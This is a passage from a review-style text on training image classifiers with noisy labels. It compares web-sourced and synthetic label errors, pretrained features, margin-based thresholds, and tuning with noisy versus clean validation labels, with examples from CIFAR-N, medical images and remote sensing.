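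Jiang and colleagues suggest that web errors do less harm because the pictures are related to the classes they are labelled with. The difference may also come from how they added the errors. Symmetric noise labels some dogs "cat", which directly contradicts the correct labels on other dogs, while labelling a toy "dog" does not. Rolnick and colleagues had also found that mislabelled pictures did less damage when they came from outside the dataset's classes.

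This helps explain why the web results differ from those on CIFAR-N. The CIFAR-N workers chose between listed classes, and their errors hurt ordinary training more than artificial errors with the same transition matrix. Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with symmetric noise, and many of their mislabelled images belonged to none of the listed classes. Whether natural errors are milder than artificial ones therefore depends on which kinds of each are compared.

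Early stopping also helped less with web noise. After peaking, accuracy fell sharply with symmetric noise but much less with web noise, where the fall on Cars was close to zero. Jiang and colleagues concluded that networks may not learn general patterns first when the errors come from the web.

The smaller fall might instead occur because the network still learns the general patterns first, then memorises the unrelated pictures without much effect on its accuracy. Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy on clean validation pictures, and this measurement can't distinguish the two explanations. They would need to track predictions on the mislabelled training pictures, many of which have no true class for the network to predict.

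*NoisywikiHow* (2023) reports a similar contrast for text, where a classifier stayed more accurate with real errors than with synthetic ones at the same rate. Data parameters, the learned temperatures that Saxena and colleagues proposed, clearly helped with the synthetic errors. But few of the methods tested worked well on both kinds.

### Pretrained models and recent results

Fine-tuning reduced the damage in many of the trials by Jiang and colleagues. On Cars with web noise, ordinary training averaged 82.4% accuracy starting from an ImageNet network and 77.7% from scratch. On Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 64.9% to 81.6%, but that test was unusually easy for a pretrained network because Mini-ImageNet's classes come from ImageNet.

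Across seven architectures, pretrained networks that were more accurate on ImageNet also tended to be more accurate after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.91 on the Mini-ImageNet web data and 0.88 on Cars. Networks trained from scratch showed no such correlation.

By 2026, a simple classifier on pretrained features could beat the elaborate methods on CIFAR-N. In *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a 2024 method that trains only a linear classifier on features from a DINOv2 model with fixed weights. It scored 95.7% on the worst CIFAR-10N labels and 83.2% on CIFAR-100N, without any mechanism for handling wrong labels. SOP+ had scored 93.2% and 67.8%.

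The comparison is unequal because the pretrained model uses a great deal of information from other images. Still, it shows that a developer with access to good features may gain more from them than from adaptive parameters.

Shi and colleagues then added an adaptive threshold. For each picture, they calculate a margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. The dog labelled "cat" has a margin of 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90. In each batch, the method sets the threshold so that a chosen share of margins falls below it. It then gives pictures with margins above the threshold more influence on an extra training term that widens margins.

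The threshold method raised accuracy to 97.2% on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, removing about a third of the remaining mistakes, and to 84.0% on CIFAR-100N. The versions with and without the added term used the same features and training procedure, so comparing them isolates the term's effect much better than the SOP+ results do.

Li and Wang found that pretrained features gave less protection than this on skin lesions. Some of the diagnoses were rare, whereas CIFAR's classes are equally common.

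*ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports leading results on synthetic and real-world benchmarks. The method keeps four running summaries of past predictions for each picture. It treats a label as clean if the loss falls steadily from the oldest summary to the newest and the predictions for two altered copies of the picture agree. It also trains two networks with three different losses, so its overall accuracy doesn't show how much the stored predictions contribute.

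The method could also treat a wrong label as correct if the network learns it from the beginning and the loss falls steadily, as might happen with the huskies labelled as wolves.

### Who chooses the settings, and with which labels?

Jiang and colleagues found that whether a method performed well or badly could depend on careful tuning. They tuned every method, which isn't standard practice. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) criticises studies of error detection for comparing a new algorithm with only one or two others and for tuning the algorithms unequally.

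Even when every method is tuned equally, the results can be unrealistic if the tuning uses clean labels. Jiang and colleagues judged every method by its best accuracy on a clean validation set. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* notes that many earlier CIFAR-10 experiments used the 10,000 clean test images to choose settings. A developer who has only noisy labels can't do either.

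In SOP, a learning-rate ratio sets the cap on each label's influence. For u, the variable that accounts for the given class, Liu and colleagues set this ratio to 10 on CIFAR-10, 1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on Clothing1M. They kept each value fixed across noise rates, but a developer with a new dataset would still have to choose from a hundredfold range.

Noisy validation labels can sometimes guide that choice, as they did for early stopping in the MNIST experiments by Baygorrea and Gomes. But the proof that a perfect classifier scores highest on noisy labels assumes that label errors depend only on the true class. Human errors also depend on the picture, so a classifier can score well by making the same mistakes as the annotators.

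*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) gives an example in which the worse of two classifiers scored higher on noisy labels. The first classifier scored 46.5% on the noisy validation set and the second scored 45.9%, but on the true labels they scored 65.8% and 69.9%. Choosing between them by the noisy scores would have lost about four points.

*When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* reports that repeating its experiments with clean validation labels made most methods more accurate but didn't change the main findings. Clean validation labels may therefore matter more for the accuracy a developer can achieve than for some general comparisons between methods.

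Shi and colleagues chose the two main settings of their threshold method by searching on validation data, although the method needs no clean validation data in principle. On CIFAR-100 with 20% synthetic noise, the method beat ordinary training across a range of thresholds, which suggests that an approximate threshold may be good enough.

### Medical and remote-sensing images

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how much accuracy is lost under realistic tuning. It reports three accuracies for each method: the best at any epoch, the average over the last few epochs, and the accuracy at the epoch that scores highest on noisy validation labels. Choosing the best epoch requires the test set, but a developer could find the epoch with the highest validation score without any clean labels.

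In remote sensing, researchers often take labels from existing land-cover maps, which may be out of date or misaligned with the pictures. A map might list a forest that loggers have since cleared, or omit a new housing estate. *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Burgert, Henkel and Demir, 2026) covers satellite pictures that can each have several labels.

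One method handles each label separately, reversing it when the network confidently predicts the opposite and temporarily ignoring it when the network's confidence is low. It also uses a version of early-learning regularization (ELR). The improvement was largest when labels were missing, or when some were missing and others wrongly added.

Burgert and colleagues injected these errors themselves, so the trial doesn't show how well the method handles the mistakes in a real map. Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026), in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, also used injected errors. They chose two datasets that people had checked repeatedly, one of aerial photographs and one of satellite images. They then changed 10% to 70% of the training labels and compared three ways of finding the errors.

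One filtering method was confident learning. Another averaged each picture's margin over training, and a third selected pictures whose internal features placed them away from the main cluster for their label. All three usually reduced the noise rate substantially. They worked least well when the errors fell on only a few wrong classes, and at high noise rates filtering could leave the data no cleaner.

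That agrees with the tipping points from Oyen and colleagues, and it matters for natural errors because people often confuse a class with only a few others. But Kröber and colleagues kept their validation labels clean and used them to choose the learning rate and batch size. To do the same, a team working from an outdated map would first have to check some of its labels by hand.
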